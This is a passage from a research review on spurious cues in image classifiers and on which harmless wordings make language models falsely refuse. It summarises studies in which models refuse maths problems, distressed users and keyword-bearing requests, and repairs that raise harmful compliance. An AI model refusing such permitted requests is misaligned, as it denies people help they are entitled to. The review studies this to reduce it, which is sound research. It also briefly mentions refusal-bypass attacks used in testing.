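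Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, rely on a similar regularity. They trained a network to recognise blond hair in CelebA photographs and found that its internal representations also grouped people by gender, age and whether they had a beard, although it had not been given those labels. Their method, PRUSC, finds such clusters, then learns which of the network's weights to delete so that the remaining network mixes the clusters within each class. The weights it keeps are unchanged. They report that this made the network more robust to several cues at once. The method assumes that the clusters reflect cues and not differences that matter for the task.

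### Which cues to repair first

A developer may not need to repair every cue. In Alavi's linear model, where the features' votes add up, a feature that agrees with the right answer with probability *u* gets a weight of log(*u*/(1 − *u*)) if the data are unlimited. Repairing a cue reduces its weight to zero. If the core feature points the right way, the classifier is right whatever the cues do, provided that

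$$w_{\text{core}} > \sum_{\text{unrepaired cues}} w_j$$

In one of Alavi's examples, the core feature agrees with the right answer 80% of the time, which gives it a weight of 1.39. Three cues agree with the right answer 95%, 88% and 60% of the time and have weights of 2.94, 1.99 and 0.41.

| Cues repaired | Combined weight of the other cues | Does the core (1.39) outweigh them? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.34 | no |
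| 95% | 2.40 | no |
| 88% and 60% | 2.94 | no |
| 95% and 88% | 0.41 | yes |

Repairing the strongest cues first reaches the threshold with the fewest repairs, and here the weakest cue needs no repair. However, stopping early can cause new errors. If only the 95% cue is repaired, the classifier starts to misclassify images in which only the 88% cue misleads, because the 95% cue no longer pushes it toward the correct class.

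Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification and removal*, also look for a small set of cues whose removal is enough. Their method needs extra labels for the training data, possibly a great many, some of which mark possible cues. It identifies the relevant labels, then uses them to build a more robust model. They show in theory and in experiments that the method finds a small sufficient set and that the resulting models learn more efficiently from limited data. The extra labels supply the outside information that the impossibility argument requires, and the developer doesn't have to know which labels matter.

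The linear model's prediction that repairing some cues does not teach a classifier to ignore the rest held clearly in Alavi's experiments on real networks. Alavi put eight cues into the cat and dog photographs and randomised four of them. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% on images where only the other four cues were misleading, in various combinations.

### When the edits are wrong

Editing thousands of images by hand is impractical, so developers increasingly use a generative model to make the edits and another model to check them. The checker should reject any edit that changes the core feature. If an edit meant to replace the background also replaces the bird, and the checker accepts it, the image keeps its old label and trains the network to treat the bird as an unreliable cue.

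If a fraction δ of the accepted edits reverse the core feature in this way, its agreement with the label falls from *p* to *p*(1 − δ) + (1 − *p*)δ, and so does its weight. Alavi derives the largest δ that the repair can tolerate:

$$\delta^* = \frac{p - \sigma(R)}{2p - 1}$$

*R* is the combined weight of the unrepaired cues, and σ converts a weight back into a probability. If the core feature is right 99% of the time and one cue that is right 95% of the time remains unrepaired, the limit is (0.99 − 0.95)/0.98, or about 4%. If every cue is repaired, the limit is 50%. A repair that covers more cues can therefore work with a less accurate checker.

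The limit can be far lower when the core feature and the unrepaired cues are perfectly reliable in training and the developer trains until the classifier fits every example. In a simulation, one bad edit among 1,000 examples reduced worst-group accuracy to 0. Only the unrepaired cues still agreed with every label, including the wrong one, so the classifier learned to depend on them. A penalty on large weights restored some tolerance for bad edits. A single ordinary training example in which the unrepaired cues mislead would also restore some.

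Alavi tested this on the bird photographs with a misleading background and watermark. With only the background randomised, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%, slightly below standard training, when 5% of the edited images contained a bird of the wrong class. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10% before the experiment. A revised formula that accounts for waterbirds being only 21% of the images gives 3%, but Alavi derived it after seeing the result.

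Automatic checks can be much worse than this. One editing model redrew the object in at least three quarters of its edits. Of the edits that a vision-language model accepted, 39% to 81% had a changed object, depending on the dataset. Pasting the original object back into each image reduced that share to about zero.

### PEEL

Alavi's procedure, PEEL (for Propose, Edit, Evaluate, Learn), puts these ideas together:

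1. Take a network with standard training and a list of candidate edits, such as swapping the background or removing a watermark.
2. Apply each edit to held-out images, and let an automatic check discard the ones that seem to alter the object.
3. Measure how far each edit moves the network's score. Keep the edits that move it significantly more than irrelevant changes, such as flipping or cropping the image.
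4. Audit 50 accepted examples of each remaining edit. Drop the edit if the true share of bad examples could plausibly be above 15%.
5. Retrain the network on images in which the surviving edits have randomised the cues.
6. Repeat until no new candidate passes.

The third step uses the score because counting changed answers can miss a cue. When a network relies on eight cues, changing one rarely changes the answer, since the other seven still support it. A version of PEEL that counted changed answers found none of the eight cues in three runs out of five. The version based on scores found all eight in every run.

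On the bird images with two cues, three edits passed the third step: swapping the background, toggling the watermark and, as a deliberately bad edit, pasting in a bird of the other class. The audit found that all 50 examples of the bad edit were wrong and removed it. Without the audit, worst-group accuracy would have been 85.6% instead of 98.2%.

The table shows worst-group accuracy. "Exact" edits swap a single layer of a composite image, so only the first three datasets allow them.

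| Training | Birds, two cues | Waterbirds | UrbanCars | CelebA (hair colour) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 66.5 | 74.1 | 20.0 | 44.8 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 85.6 | 86.3 | 80.5 | 87.6 |
| Last-layer retraining, with group labels | 89.6 | 92.2 | 86.9 | 89.9 |
| PEEL, exact edits | 98.2 | 94.0 | 94.1 | – |
| PEEL, generated edits | 78.9 | 80.0 | 72.0 | 42.8 |

With exact edits, PEEL beat both methods that use group labels on all three datasets where such edits exist. On UrbanCars its gaps were −0.5, −2.1 and +0.5 at 97.3% in-distribution accuracy. The comparison favours PEEL, because its candidate list already included the cues that the benchmarks' designers had planted, and it had a perfect tool for changing them. Alavi also did not tune the competing methods, and some scored below their published results.

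The row for generated edits comes from a version that needs no list. It compares images the network got wrong, or nearly wrong, with images it got right by a wide margin. One model describes the images, and another generates hypotheses about how the two sets differ, for example that seaside settings are more common in one. An image generator then adds or removes the suspected feature. When this version could choose from the exact edits instead, it scored within about half a point of ordinary PEEL, so the hypotheses were mostly good enough.

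The main weakness was the image generator, which rarely damaged the object being classified but changed the type of background in only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits. In one set of runs on UrbanCars, edits aimed mostly at backgrounds made the classifier worse where backgrounds mislead, widening the background gap from −8.3 to −12.1. The object gap narrowed from −10.1 to −2.8 because repainting the background also painted over the co-occurring object. On CelebA the cue is gender, which was hard to change without altering the person's hair, and accuracy ended up slightly below that of standard training. Generated edits did best on one of two sets of dog photographs, where they reached 46.5%, compared with 44.1% for last-layer retraining with group labels.

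### What an edit would be in text

The text equivalent of swapping an image's background is changing a word, phrase or style without changing the correct answer. Alavi tried this on natural language inference. A language model received each pair of sentences with its correct label and rewrote it following one of 12 instructions, such as adding or removing negation, increasing the overlap between the sentences or changing the names. A separate inference model checked that the label was still correct.

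The gains were modest. BERT's accuracy on HANS, the test for reliance on word overlap, rose from 59.0% to 62.4% with PEEL and to 64.7% when Alavi simply trained on all 12 kinds of rewrite for the same number of steps. Product of experts, which was given information about the overlap cue in advance, reached 69.8%, but its accuracy on ordinary MNLI data fell by 1.3 points. At most 2.1% of the accepted rewrites were the kind that HANS tests, in which all the words overlap but the first sentence doesn't imply the second. The version without a list never identified overlap as a cue. It looked for differences in the wording and style of the sentences, while overlap is a relation between two sentences.

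Cue labels are easier to get for text than for images, because a program can check whether a text contains a given word. But thousands of words may be cues, and most combinations of them are too rare to balance. Last Layer Ensemble would need an output layer for each kind of rewrite, and Li and colleagues tested it only on images. EVaLS seems the least promising of these methods. On the image benchmarks, it split the held-out data into subsets whose shares of unusual examples differed by an average of 28.7 points. In the classes that the researchers checked in MNLI and CivilComments, the difference was only 1 or 2 points, so they didn't apply the full method to either dataset.

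Bad edits are also more likely in text, since a single word can change the right answer. In Alavi's audits, instructions to add negation were among the riskiest. In the manual check of UNMASK's edits, 6% had changed the correct label. That rate would exceed the 4% limit in the earlier example if a developer trained on such edits.

In refusal training, an edit would reword a request without changing what it would help someone do, and keep its label, "refuse" or "answer". If an edit turned a request to kill a person into one to kill a computer process but kept the label "refuse", it would train the model to make the kind of false refusal that the repair is meant to remove. An edit that made a harmless request harmful but kept the label "answer" would train the model to comply with harmful requests.

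## Which harmless wording triggers refusals, and whether a repair moves the trigger

Most methods for repairing several cues at once need a list of the cues. Developers of language models rarely have one for refusals, because harmful requests contain a lot of harmless wording, and training may link any of it to refusal. To find out which wording matters, researchers have removed the harm from harmful requests, changed the refusals in the training data, and added emotional language to requests that models otherwise answer. Showing that a repair moves the trigger from one wording to another is harder, and no published experiment seems to have done so directly.

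### Removing the harm from harmful requests

Xue and colleagues define a refusal trigger as the wording in a harmful training request that doesn't show harmful intent. To extract these triggers, they asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out the harmless events in each request and rewrite the request around them. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became one for steps to access a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. They kept a rewritten request only if GPT-4o would answer it.

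GPT-4o then paraphrased each remainder at three levels. Level 1 changes the words but keeps every person, thing and action. Level 2 may drop one of these, and level 3 may drop any number of them. In the example, the level 3 version is a question about how to obtain documents safely from an office, with no mention of a cabinet.

The researchers tested these requests on two models: an "uncensored" version of Llama 3, which refused very little before they trained it to refuse, and Llama 2, which already refused some harmless requests. They trained Llama 2 on refusals that begin with a few words of agreement, to teach it to refuse even after it had started to comply. Each model had one version trained only on refusals and another trained on both refusals and ordinary harmless requests, with the harmless requests given 80% of the weight. The table shows the percentage of requests refused.

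| Requests | Llama 3, before | Refusals only | With harmless data | Llama 2, before | Refusals only | With harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainders | 3.6 | 100.0 | 71.4 | 22.2 | 94.7 | 66.9 |
| Level 1 | 3.2 | 100.0 | 70.6 | 16.6 | 94.4 | 66.1 |
| Level 2 | 3.2 | 99.6 | 64.3 | 14.9 | 92.0 | 62.3 |
| Level 3 | 2.0 | 96.4 | 45.4 | 3.2 | 61.9 | 31.7 |

The refusals-only columns are weaker evidence about triggers than the columns with harmless data, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything. Level 1 paraphrases drew nearly as many refusals as the remainders, so the exact words mattered little. Refusals fell when the paraphrase left out parts of the original situation, which suggests the model had linked refusal to the people, things and actions in the harmful requests.

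Llama 2 already refused the remainders more often than the level 3 paraphrases before this training, but the training also had a larger effect on the remainders. With harmless data included, it raised Llama 2's refusals by 45 points for the remainders and 29 points for the level 3 paraphrases. For Llama 3, the increases were 68 and 43 points.

The experiment has no comparison group of harmless requests unrelated to the training data, and these models can falsely refuse many kinds of requests. In another run with ordinary harmless data, the same Llama 3 model refused 96% of a set of school maths problems, which share almost nothing with requests to steal documents. The trend across the three levels is therefore better evidence for triggers than any single refusal rate. The researchers also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", which can misclassify some answers.

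The experiment also doesn't show which part of a remainder is the trigger. A remainder may contain both a general phrase like "Can you help me" and a specific event like making a video, and the paraphrases change several of these elements at once. A developer who wanted to repair one cue would need to test each element separately.

### Similarity inside the model

Xue and colleagues also tested whether harmless requests that resemble the triggers are more likely to draw a refusal. They measured resemblance from the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes from a request. For a request *q* and a trigger *t*, they averaged the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last token (the last piece of text the model reads) over a set of layers *L*, from the 15th onward:

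$$s(q,t) = \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{l \in L} \cos\big(h_l(q),\, h_l(t)\big)$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means two lists point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no direction in common. The researchers used Llama 2 after training it only on refusals. For each request in Koala, a set of ordinary chat prompts, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers and averaged their similarity scores. Refused requests were closer to the triggers than answered ones.

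This agrees with the explanation that refusals spread to requests the model processes similarly, but it doesn't show that the similarity causes the refusals. At the last token, the deeper layers already contain information about the response the model is about to give. The trained model refused about 95% of the triggers, so a Koala request it is about to refuse may resemble them for that reason alone. Measuring similarity in the model before refusal training would avoid this problem, because the scores could then predict later refusals without already reflecting them.

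### Creating a trigger on purpose

A stronger test is to change the training data and see which harmless requests the model refuses. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) does this by changing the refusals. A typical refusal in training data has a stock statement, such as an apology for being unable to help, followed by reasons. Kim and Kim trained the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier instruction training, on 1,024 ordinary instructions and 256 harmful requests.

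The model answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest when its training refusals had both a fixed opening and reasons, and 71% when they had only the reasons. Adding "Thank you for asking!" before the reasons reduced this to 44%, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Much of the effect therefore seems to come from starting every response to a harmful request the same way, which makes it easy for the model to connect that opening to surface features of the requests.

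Kim and Kim then chose five alarming keywords: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" and "shoot". They trained five versions of the model on the same harmful requests. In each version's training data, the stock statement appeared only in the roughly 51 responses to requests containing one of the keywords, and the other responses gave only reasons. They tested every version on 50 harmless requests per keyword, so each request counts for 2 percentage points. The table shows the percentage answered.

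| Harmless requests with | No stock statements | Statements tied to this keyword | Statements tied to another keyword |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 80 | 70 | 80–86 |
| "kill" | 82 | 76 | 80–86 |
| "money" | 60 | 36 | 42 |
| "steal" | 64 | 52 | 64–70 |
| "shoot" | 88 | 72 | 88–90 |

In all five cases, tying the statement to a keyword made the model answer fewer harmless requests containing that keyword. The harmful requests were identical across versions, so this is direct evidence that training can turn a particular word into a refusal trigger.

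The model answered 18 points fewer of the harmless requests containing "money" in every version that tied the stock statement to a different word, although Kim and Kim describe its performance on the other keywords as comparable. Tying the statement to "money" itself lowered the figure by only 6 more points. The model may already have been close to refusing many harmless requests about money, so that stock statements anywhere in the training data were enough to make it refuse some of them. The 18-point drop is nine requests out of 50, but it shows that training on one word can change refusals of requests containing another.

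The researchers also deleted words one at a time, measured how the model's uncertainty about the first token of its response changed, and classified the influential words by hand. For the model trained with stock statements, these were alarming words in 48 of 79 XSTest prompts, words with little meaning in 24, and words that carried the meaning of the request in 7. For the model trained only on reasons, they were words that carried the meaning of the request in 78 of the 79. Uncertainty about the first token isn't the same as a tendency to refuse. Still, if the classification is right, a developer who repairs only a list of alarming words in the model trained with stock statements could miss the influential word in 31 of the 79 prompts (about 39%).

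### Distress and other triggers

Wording can also cause refusals without resembling anything in a harmful request. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put a calm or a distressed sentence before the same request. In one pair, the user says their thoughts are either calm or racing, then asks how to construct a fictional narrative that resembles a deception. Llama-3.1-8B explained how after the calm version, but after the distressed one it refused and suggested contacting a mental health professional.

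The researchers wrote 48 pairs of opening sentences and combined them with 256 harmless and 256 harmful requests from existing test sets. A human rater and GPT-4o scored the distressed requests 2.73 points higher for distress on a five-point scale. In a sample of 64 complete pairs, neither found an opening that changed a request's purpose or whether it was harmful. This check matters because distress is sometimes relevant to safety, for instance when someone asks about drug doses.

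Opening a harmless request with a sentence expressing distress raised the refusal rate from 17.2% to 21.4% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 6.3% to 22.9% in Qwen3-8B. The test included opening sentences not used in earlier stages of the study, so the effect doesn't depend on a few particular sentences. The refusal rate on harmful requests showed no consistent change.

The increase for Llama is only a few of the 128 harmless requests tested. The 21.4% is an average that gives three source datasets equal weight, although the published rates imply that one had 64 requests and the others 32 each. Counting every request equally gives 19.5%. The increase for Qwen is much larger and remains large under either method.

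A second measure shows the effect before the model has written anything. Miao and colleagues fixed two equal-sized sets of possible first tokens, one typical of refusals and one typical of compliance, and computed

$$M = \log \frac{P(\text{first token is a refusal token})}{P(\text{first token is a compliance token})}$$

Distress raised *M* by an average of 0.73 in Llama and 3.23 in Qwen. For a typical request, that roughly doubles the odds of a refusal token over a compliance token in Llama and multiplies them by about 25 in Qwen.

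The earlier *Beyond Over-Refusal* (Yuan, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extended XSTest to 12 types of harmless prompt, including 35 prompts with strong emotion, such as one about wanting to burn every memory of someone who hurt the user. Three of the four models tested refused none of these 35, and the fourth refused one. This is compatible with the results of Miao and colleagues, who tested different models and added distress to requests that were already borderline. In the *Beyond Over-Refusal* prompts, the emotion is the subject of the request and there is little else to refuse.

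Triggers also differ between models. Yuan and colleagues found that DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of harmless prompts about fictional characters' private details, while Llama-3.3 refused 4%. Qwen2-VL refused 49% of role-play prompts, such as one asking it to play a mage who kills with dream magic, while DeepSeek-R1 refused none. No model refused any request for a definition. A repair that works for one model may therefore target wording that causes no problem in another.

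### Why correct labels do not prevent false refusals

Developers can add harmless requests with alarming wording to the training set and label them "answer". Models trained this way still refuse some of them. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, explain this by looking at how training on harmful requests affects the response to harmless ones. For a harmless request *x*, they define the model's preference for refusing as

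$$m(x) = \log p(\text{refusal} \mid x) - \log p(\text{helpful answer} \mid x)$$

A training step follows a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how the error changes with each weight in the model. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient from harmful requests paired with refusals. Let $g_{\text{refuse}}$ be the gradient that would come from pairing *x* with a refusal, and $g_{\text{answer}}$ the gradient from pairing it with the correct, helpful answer. A small step of size η on the harmful requests changes *m* by about

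$$\Delta m \approx \eta\; \bar g \cdot (g_{\text{refuse}} - g_{\text{answer}})$$

The dot product is positive when the harmful requests push the weights more toward refusing *x* than toward answering it. As an invented example, if $\bar g \cdot g_{\text{refuse}}$ is 5, $\bar g \cdot g_{\text{answer}}$ is 2 and η is 0.01, each step raises *m* by 0.03, which increases the odds of refusing rather than answering by about 3%. If nothing else changed, 100 such steps would multiply those odds by about 20, even though no training example paired *x* with a refusal.

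Training on *x* with its correct label pushes the other way, so the result depends on which influence is stronger. Chen and colleagues found that gradients from harmful requests are very similar, probably in part because refusals are so repetitive. These gradients therefore add up over many steps, while gradients from harmless requests vary much more and partly cancel out.

The researchers checked the explanation on Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama 2, using 200 harmless requests that tend to draw refusals and were held out of training. In 70% to 84% of cases, a condition held that guarantees *m* will increase after a small enough step on harmful requests. In the remaining cases, the condition doesn't determine whether *m* rises or falls.

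The researchers also compared hidden states across layers by projecting them onto a few dimensions that capture most of their variation. At layer 13 of the smaller Llama 2 model, harmful requests and harmless ones with alarming wording formed visibly separate groups. In deeper layers the groups overlapped more. They describe this overlap as visual, and the groups may still be separate in the full set of dimensions. They also say their gradient analysis doesn't show that this influence is the only cause of false refusals.

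This explanation suggests that a repair might move the trigger. A developer who repairs false refusals usually keeps harmful requests in the training set so that the model still refuses those. If the added harmless requests all use wording A, they make the model less likely to refuse harmless requests with that wording, while the harmful requests may continue to make it more likely to refuse harmless requests with wording B. False refusals of wording B could then become more common than before the repair. Chen and colleagues didn't test this prediction.

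### What would show that a trigger had moved

A trigger has moved if, after a repair aimed at wording A, the model refuses harmless requests with wording B more often than it did immediately before the repair. This requires the same set of B requests at both times. Finding many refusals with wording B afterwards isn't enough, because wording B may have been a trigger all along. The percentages of harmless requests refused in this table are invented:

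| What happened | Wording A, before → after | Wording B, before → after | Neutral wording, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trigger moved to B | 40 → 10 | 5 → 20 | 2 → 2 |
| B was a trigger all along | 40 → 10 | 20 → 20 | 2 → 2 |
| The model refuses more of everything else | 40 → 10 | 5 → 20 | 2 → 17 |

Someone who tests only wording A before the repair and adds wording B afterwards would see 20% refusals for B in all three cases. New test sets often create this situation. If a model does well on the old test and badly on a newer one with different vocabulary, the model may already have had a weakness that the old test didn't cover.

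The neutral requests distinguish the first case from the third. Subtracting the change for neutral wording from the change for B gives 15 points in the first case and 0 in the other two. A developer should also choose wording B before looking at the results, because with 50 candidate words and a few dozen requests for each, some refusal rates will rise by chance.

Even this comparison would not show amplification, because the repair may have removed other wording that had made the model more likely to answer. To measure reliance on B, a researcher could replace it with a harmless synonym, as Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita did with finished models, and compare how much refusals drop before and after the repair.

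### The indirect evidence

Published repairs are usually tested on whole benchmarks, which differ in topic, style and difficulty as well as vocabulary. Chen and colleagues compared six ways of reducing false refusals on three models, with GPT-5.1 judging the responses. In 16 of the 18 combinations, the repaired model answered more harmless requests than the original on all five test sets. Both exceptions were on Gemma-7B. One was ordinary training on 200 harmful requests, 200 ordinary harmless ones and 100 harmless ones with alarming wording. The other was SCANS, which steers the model's internal activations while it responds. The table shows the percentage of harmless requests answered.

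| Test set | Requests | Original Gemma-7B | Ordinary training | SCANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 225 | 69.8 | 80.9 | 56.0 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,269 | 62.3 | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| PHTest | 2,052 | 86.0 | 85.3 | 82.0 |
| OKTest | 300 | 64.0 | 74.7 | 56.3 |
| CoCoNot | 379 | 76.5 | 81.0 | 83.9 |

After ordinary training, Gemma answered more of the requests in XSTest and OKTest but fewer in OR-Bench-Hard, even though the training set included 50 requests from OR-Bench-Hard. SCANS had the opposite effect on all three sets. Some of these changes are too large to be noise, so a repair can reduce false refusals on one kind of request and increase them on another. This is the pattern one would expect if repairs moved triggers around, but neither repair targeted one particular wording, so the results don't show which wording was responsible.

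Miao and colleagues report a similar result on a much smaller scale. They applied an existing method that removes a single "refusal direction" from the activations of Llama-3.1-8B. The refusal rate for distressed but harmless requests fell from 14% to 9% on OR-Bench but rose from 16% to 34% on XSTest. The XSTest sample had 32 requests, so the rise is from 5 refusals to 11.

Their own repair, which gives the paper its name, targets distress, but they didn't test whether it created a new trigger. They calculated how distress shifts the activations linked to refusal and subtracted that shift when the model processed distressed requests. Subtracting the shift at its calculated size lowered refusals from 21.4% to 18.8% in Llama and from 22.9% to 18.0% in Qwen. At 20 times that size for Llama and 10 times for Qwen, refusals fell to 7.3% in both. For Llama this is far below the 17.2% for calm requests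 before the repair, so the stronger correction did more than undo the effect of distress. They tested the repair only on distressed requests, so its effect on refusals of calm requests is unknown.

Xue and colleagues' repair, which trains a model to answer the triggers themselves, offers some evidence that a repair doesn't move the trigger. Compared with training on ordinary harmless data, it lowered refusals on every harmless test set where there were any. Its effect was narrow, however. When they built the harmless training data from level 2 or level 3 paraphrases, the model refused 55% or 60% of the Koala requests, compared with 21% when they used the triggers. The repaired models also still refused more than half of the harmless requests in OR-Bench-Hard. The repair didn't reach the triggers behind those refusals, but nothing suggests that it created them, since refusals there were even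 more common without it.

Ravichander, Stacey and Rei found that when they planted two cues for a text classifier, repairing one usually increased its reliance on the other. No one has tested whether repairing one refusal trigger in a language model strengthens others in the same way. The refusal studies described here used mostly English prompts, so they show little about whether a repair in one language changes refusals in another.

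A researcher could use Kim and Kim's method to run the missing experiment. They would first train a model with stock refusal statements for all five keywords, so that each keyword becomes a trigger of known origin, and then add harmless requests containing only "kill" to the training data. Refusal rates for the other four keywords, and for requests with none of the five, would show whether the repair had weakened the other triggers, strengthened them or left them unchanged.

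## Fewer false refusals, or fewer refusals of every kind

False refusals can fall because a model gets better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones, or only because its threshold for refusing anything rises. Signal detection theory provides separate measures of the model's ability to tell the requests apart and its threshold for refusing.

### Measuring threshold and discrimination

Suppose a model gives each request a suspicion score and refuses when the score is above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests form a bell curve, and those of harmful requests form another with the same spread, centred on a higher score. Discrimination, written *d′*, is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a study of how language models decide when to act, measures the threshold from the midpoint between the peaks, so a value of 0 favours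 neither refusing harmless requests nor answering harmful ones.

Nobody can see the two curves, but the two refusal rates are enough to estimate both quantities. The function *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0, *z*(84%) is about 1 and *z*(98%) is about 2. If *H* is the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones, then

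$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)]$$

A higher *c* means a higher threshold, so the model refuses less.

In the earlier invented example, false refusals fell from 50% to 20% and harmful compliance rose from 2% to 10%. The repair raised *d′* from 2.05 to 2.12 and *c* from −1.03 to −0.22. The model became only slightly better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and the main change was that it refused both kinds less often.

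One weakness of the method is that *z* is infinite when a refusal rate is 0% or 100%. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) deals with this by adding half a refusal to each refusal count and one request to each request total. A model that makes no errors then scores about 3.6 on a test of 8 harmful and 20 harmless requests, but about 6.0 on a test of 600 harmful and 250 harmless requests. Very high values therefore depend partly on the size of the test.

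Second, the formula assumes that both curves have the same spread. If scores vary more for harmful requests than for harmless ones, *d′* can change when only the threshold has moved. Suppose the harmless scores have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the harmful scores have mean 2 and standard deviation 2. Then *d′* is 1.0 with the threshold at 0 and 1.5 with the threshold at 1. The spreads can't be estimated from one pair of refusal rates, so a modest change in *d′* after a large change in threshold is weak evidence that the model's ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones has changed.

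### Training on harmless data that match the triggers

Xue and colleagues propose a repair that changes the harmless requests in refusal training. Developers often take these from a general collection such as Alpaca, which supplied about 22,000 examples in this study. The researchers replaced them with 248 requests built from their refusal triggers.

They compared the two kinds of harmless data in four settings. In two, they used ordinary supervised training on "uncensored" versions of Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5. In the third, they trained Llama 2 on refusals that begin with a few words of agreement. In the fourth, they trained Llama 3 by reinforcement learning, with a rule-based reward that depends on whether a response is harmful.

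Xue and colleagues didn't calculate *d′*, so the values below are derived from their published refusal rates, averaged over five harmless and three harmful test sets, with each set weighted equally. The last column uses only JailbreakBench, which has 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones in a similar format, and applies the correction for rates of 0% and 100%.

| Setting | Harmless training data | False refusals (%) | Harmful compliance (%) | *d′*, all test sets | *d′*, JailbreakBench |
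|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, supervised | Alpaca | 89.6 | 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.88 |
| | Trigger-matched | 28.5 | 4.4 | 2.28 | 1.67 |
| Qwen 2.5, supervised | Alpaca | 67.5 | 0.25 | 2.35 | 1.32 |
| | Trigger-matched | 28.5 | 3.2 | 2.43 | 1.51 |
| Llama 2, supervised | Alpaca | 57.3 | 7.2 | 1.28 | 1.20 |
| | Trigger-matched | 22.2 | 12.0 | 1.94 | 1.88 |
| Llama 3, reinforcement | Alpaca | 34.9 | 2.8 | 2.29 | 2.14 |
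| | Trigger-matched | 16.2 | 13.3 | 2.10 | 2.51 |

In every setting, the trigger-matched data cut false refusals by more than half and raised harmful compliance. (The researchers tested Llama 2 with an attack designed to get around refusals, so its compliance rates aren't comparable with the others.)

One can estimate the threshold's effect by keeping the *d′* of the Alpaca version and raising its threshold until its false refusals match those of the repaired model. For Llama 3 with supervised training, this would give 22% harmful compliance. The repaired model had only 4.4%, so it separated the requests better. For Qwen 2.5, the same calculation gives 3.7%, and the repaired model had 3.2%, so a higher threshold would have produced almost all of Qwen's improvement on the averaged test sets. With reinforcement learning, the repaired model did worse than a higher threshold would have, with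 13.3% harmful compliance instead of 9.6%.

These conclusions depend on the test sets. Two of the five harmless sets are school maths problems and database queries. After training with Alpaca, Llama 3 refused 96% of the maths problems and 99% of the queries. The repair lowered these figures to 1% and 5%, a large practical gain, but test sets for false refusals don't usually cover refusals to do arithmetic. Without these two sets, *d′* for Llama 3 rises only from 1.60 to 1.83, and for Qwen it falls from 2.05 to 1.93.

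On JailbreakBench alone, *d′* rises in all four settings, including the one where it fell when calculated from the averages. But the Alpaca versions complied with none of the 100 harmful requests, so the correction for extreme rates determines one of the two terms in their *d′*.

Qwen's result also depends on a few requests. The rate of 0.25% comes from only three harmful requests that got no refusal, two in one test set and one in another. If there had been six, *d′* for the Alpaca version would have been 2.12, and the repair would seem to have improved it by 0.30 instead of 0.07. The researchers identified refusals by searching for phrases, a method that could easily misjudge three responses.

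Whether the repair is worthwhile depends on how bad a false refusal is compared with answering a harmful request. If a model received equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the repair would prevent about 16 false refusals for each additional harmful request the model answered in the first setting, 13 in the second, 7 in the third and fewer than 2 in the fourth. In practice these numbers would be much higher because most users send far more harmless requests than harmful ones, though most ordinary requests are less likely to be falsely refused than the ones in these tests.

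Two statements in the paper don't match its tables. According to the text, the method reduces false refusals to below the baseline, which in the tables is the model before refusal training. But for Llama 3 with supervised training, the baseline refused 6.5% of the harmless requests and the repaired model refused 28.5%. The paper also defines its "Avg" column as the mean of the two error rates, but in the table for supervised training it is their sum. Using the sum doesn't change which method ranks first. In the table for the other two settings, the column matches neither the mean nor the sum, so the rates for individual test sets are safer to use.

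A model can refuse more often without getting better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. When Xue and colleagues trained Llama 3 on the looser level 2 and level 3 paraphrases instead of the closely matched data, false refusals of ordinary chat prompts rose from 21% to 55% and 60%, while harmful compliance on one test set fell from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%. The corresponding values of *d′* are 2.2, 1.7 and 1.5, so the closely matched data gave the best discrimination and the looser versions mainly made the model more cautious.

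### Repairs that leave the model's weights unchanged

Developers can also try to reduce false refusals after training. Yuan and colleagues, whose *Beyond Over-Refusal* extended XSTest, used a method called SHAP to estimate how much each word in a prompt contributed to a refusal. The results agreed with the sensitive words they had marked themselves in 82% of cases. They then tried three repairs: telling the model to ignore the flagged word, having a language model rephrase the prompt, and reducing the model's attention to the flagged word.

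They tested each repair on both harmful and harmless prompts. Each cell gives the percentage of harmless prompts that the model answered, then the percentage of harmful prompts that it answered. The last row is the average *d′* over the four models, calculated from these rates.

| Model | No repair | Ignore the word | Rephrase the prompt | Reduce attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 94.0 / 39.0 | 95.4 / 40.5 | 97.9 / 43.2 | 96.8 / 50.0 |
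| Llama 2 13B | 86.8 / 28.5 | 92.1 / 30.5 | 97.5 / 32.0 | 96.4 / 44.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 88.4 / 65.0 | 91.5 / 68.5 | 96.8 / 68.0 | 93.6 / 78.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.6 / 68.5 | 93.0 / 71.0 | 98.7 / 70.0 | 96.0 / 71.5 |
| Average *d′* | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.4 |

Harmful compliance rose in all 12 cases. The abstract says that the repairs maintain "robust safety protections", but the paper's discussion says that the repairs can weaken refusals of harmful requests, which fits the table better. Even before the repairs, two of the four models answered about two thirds of the harmful prompts.

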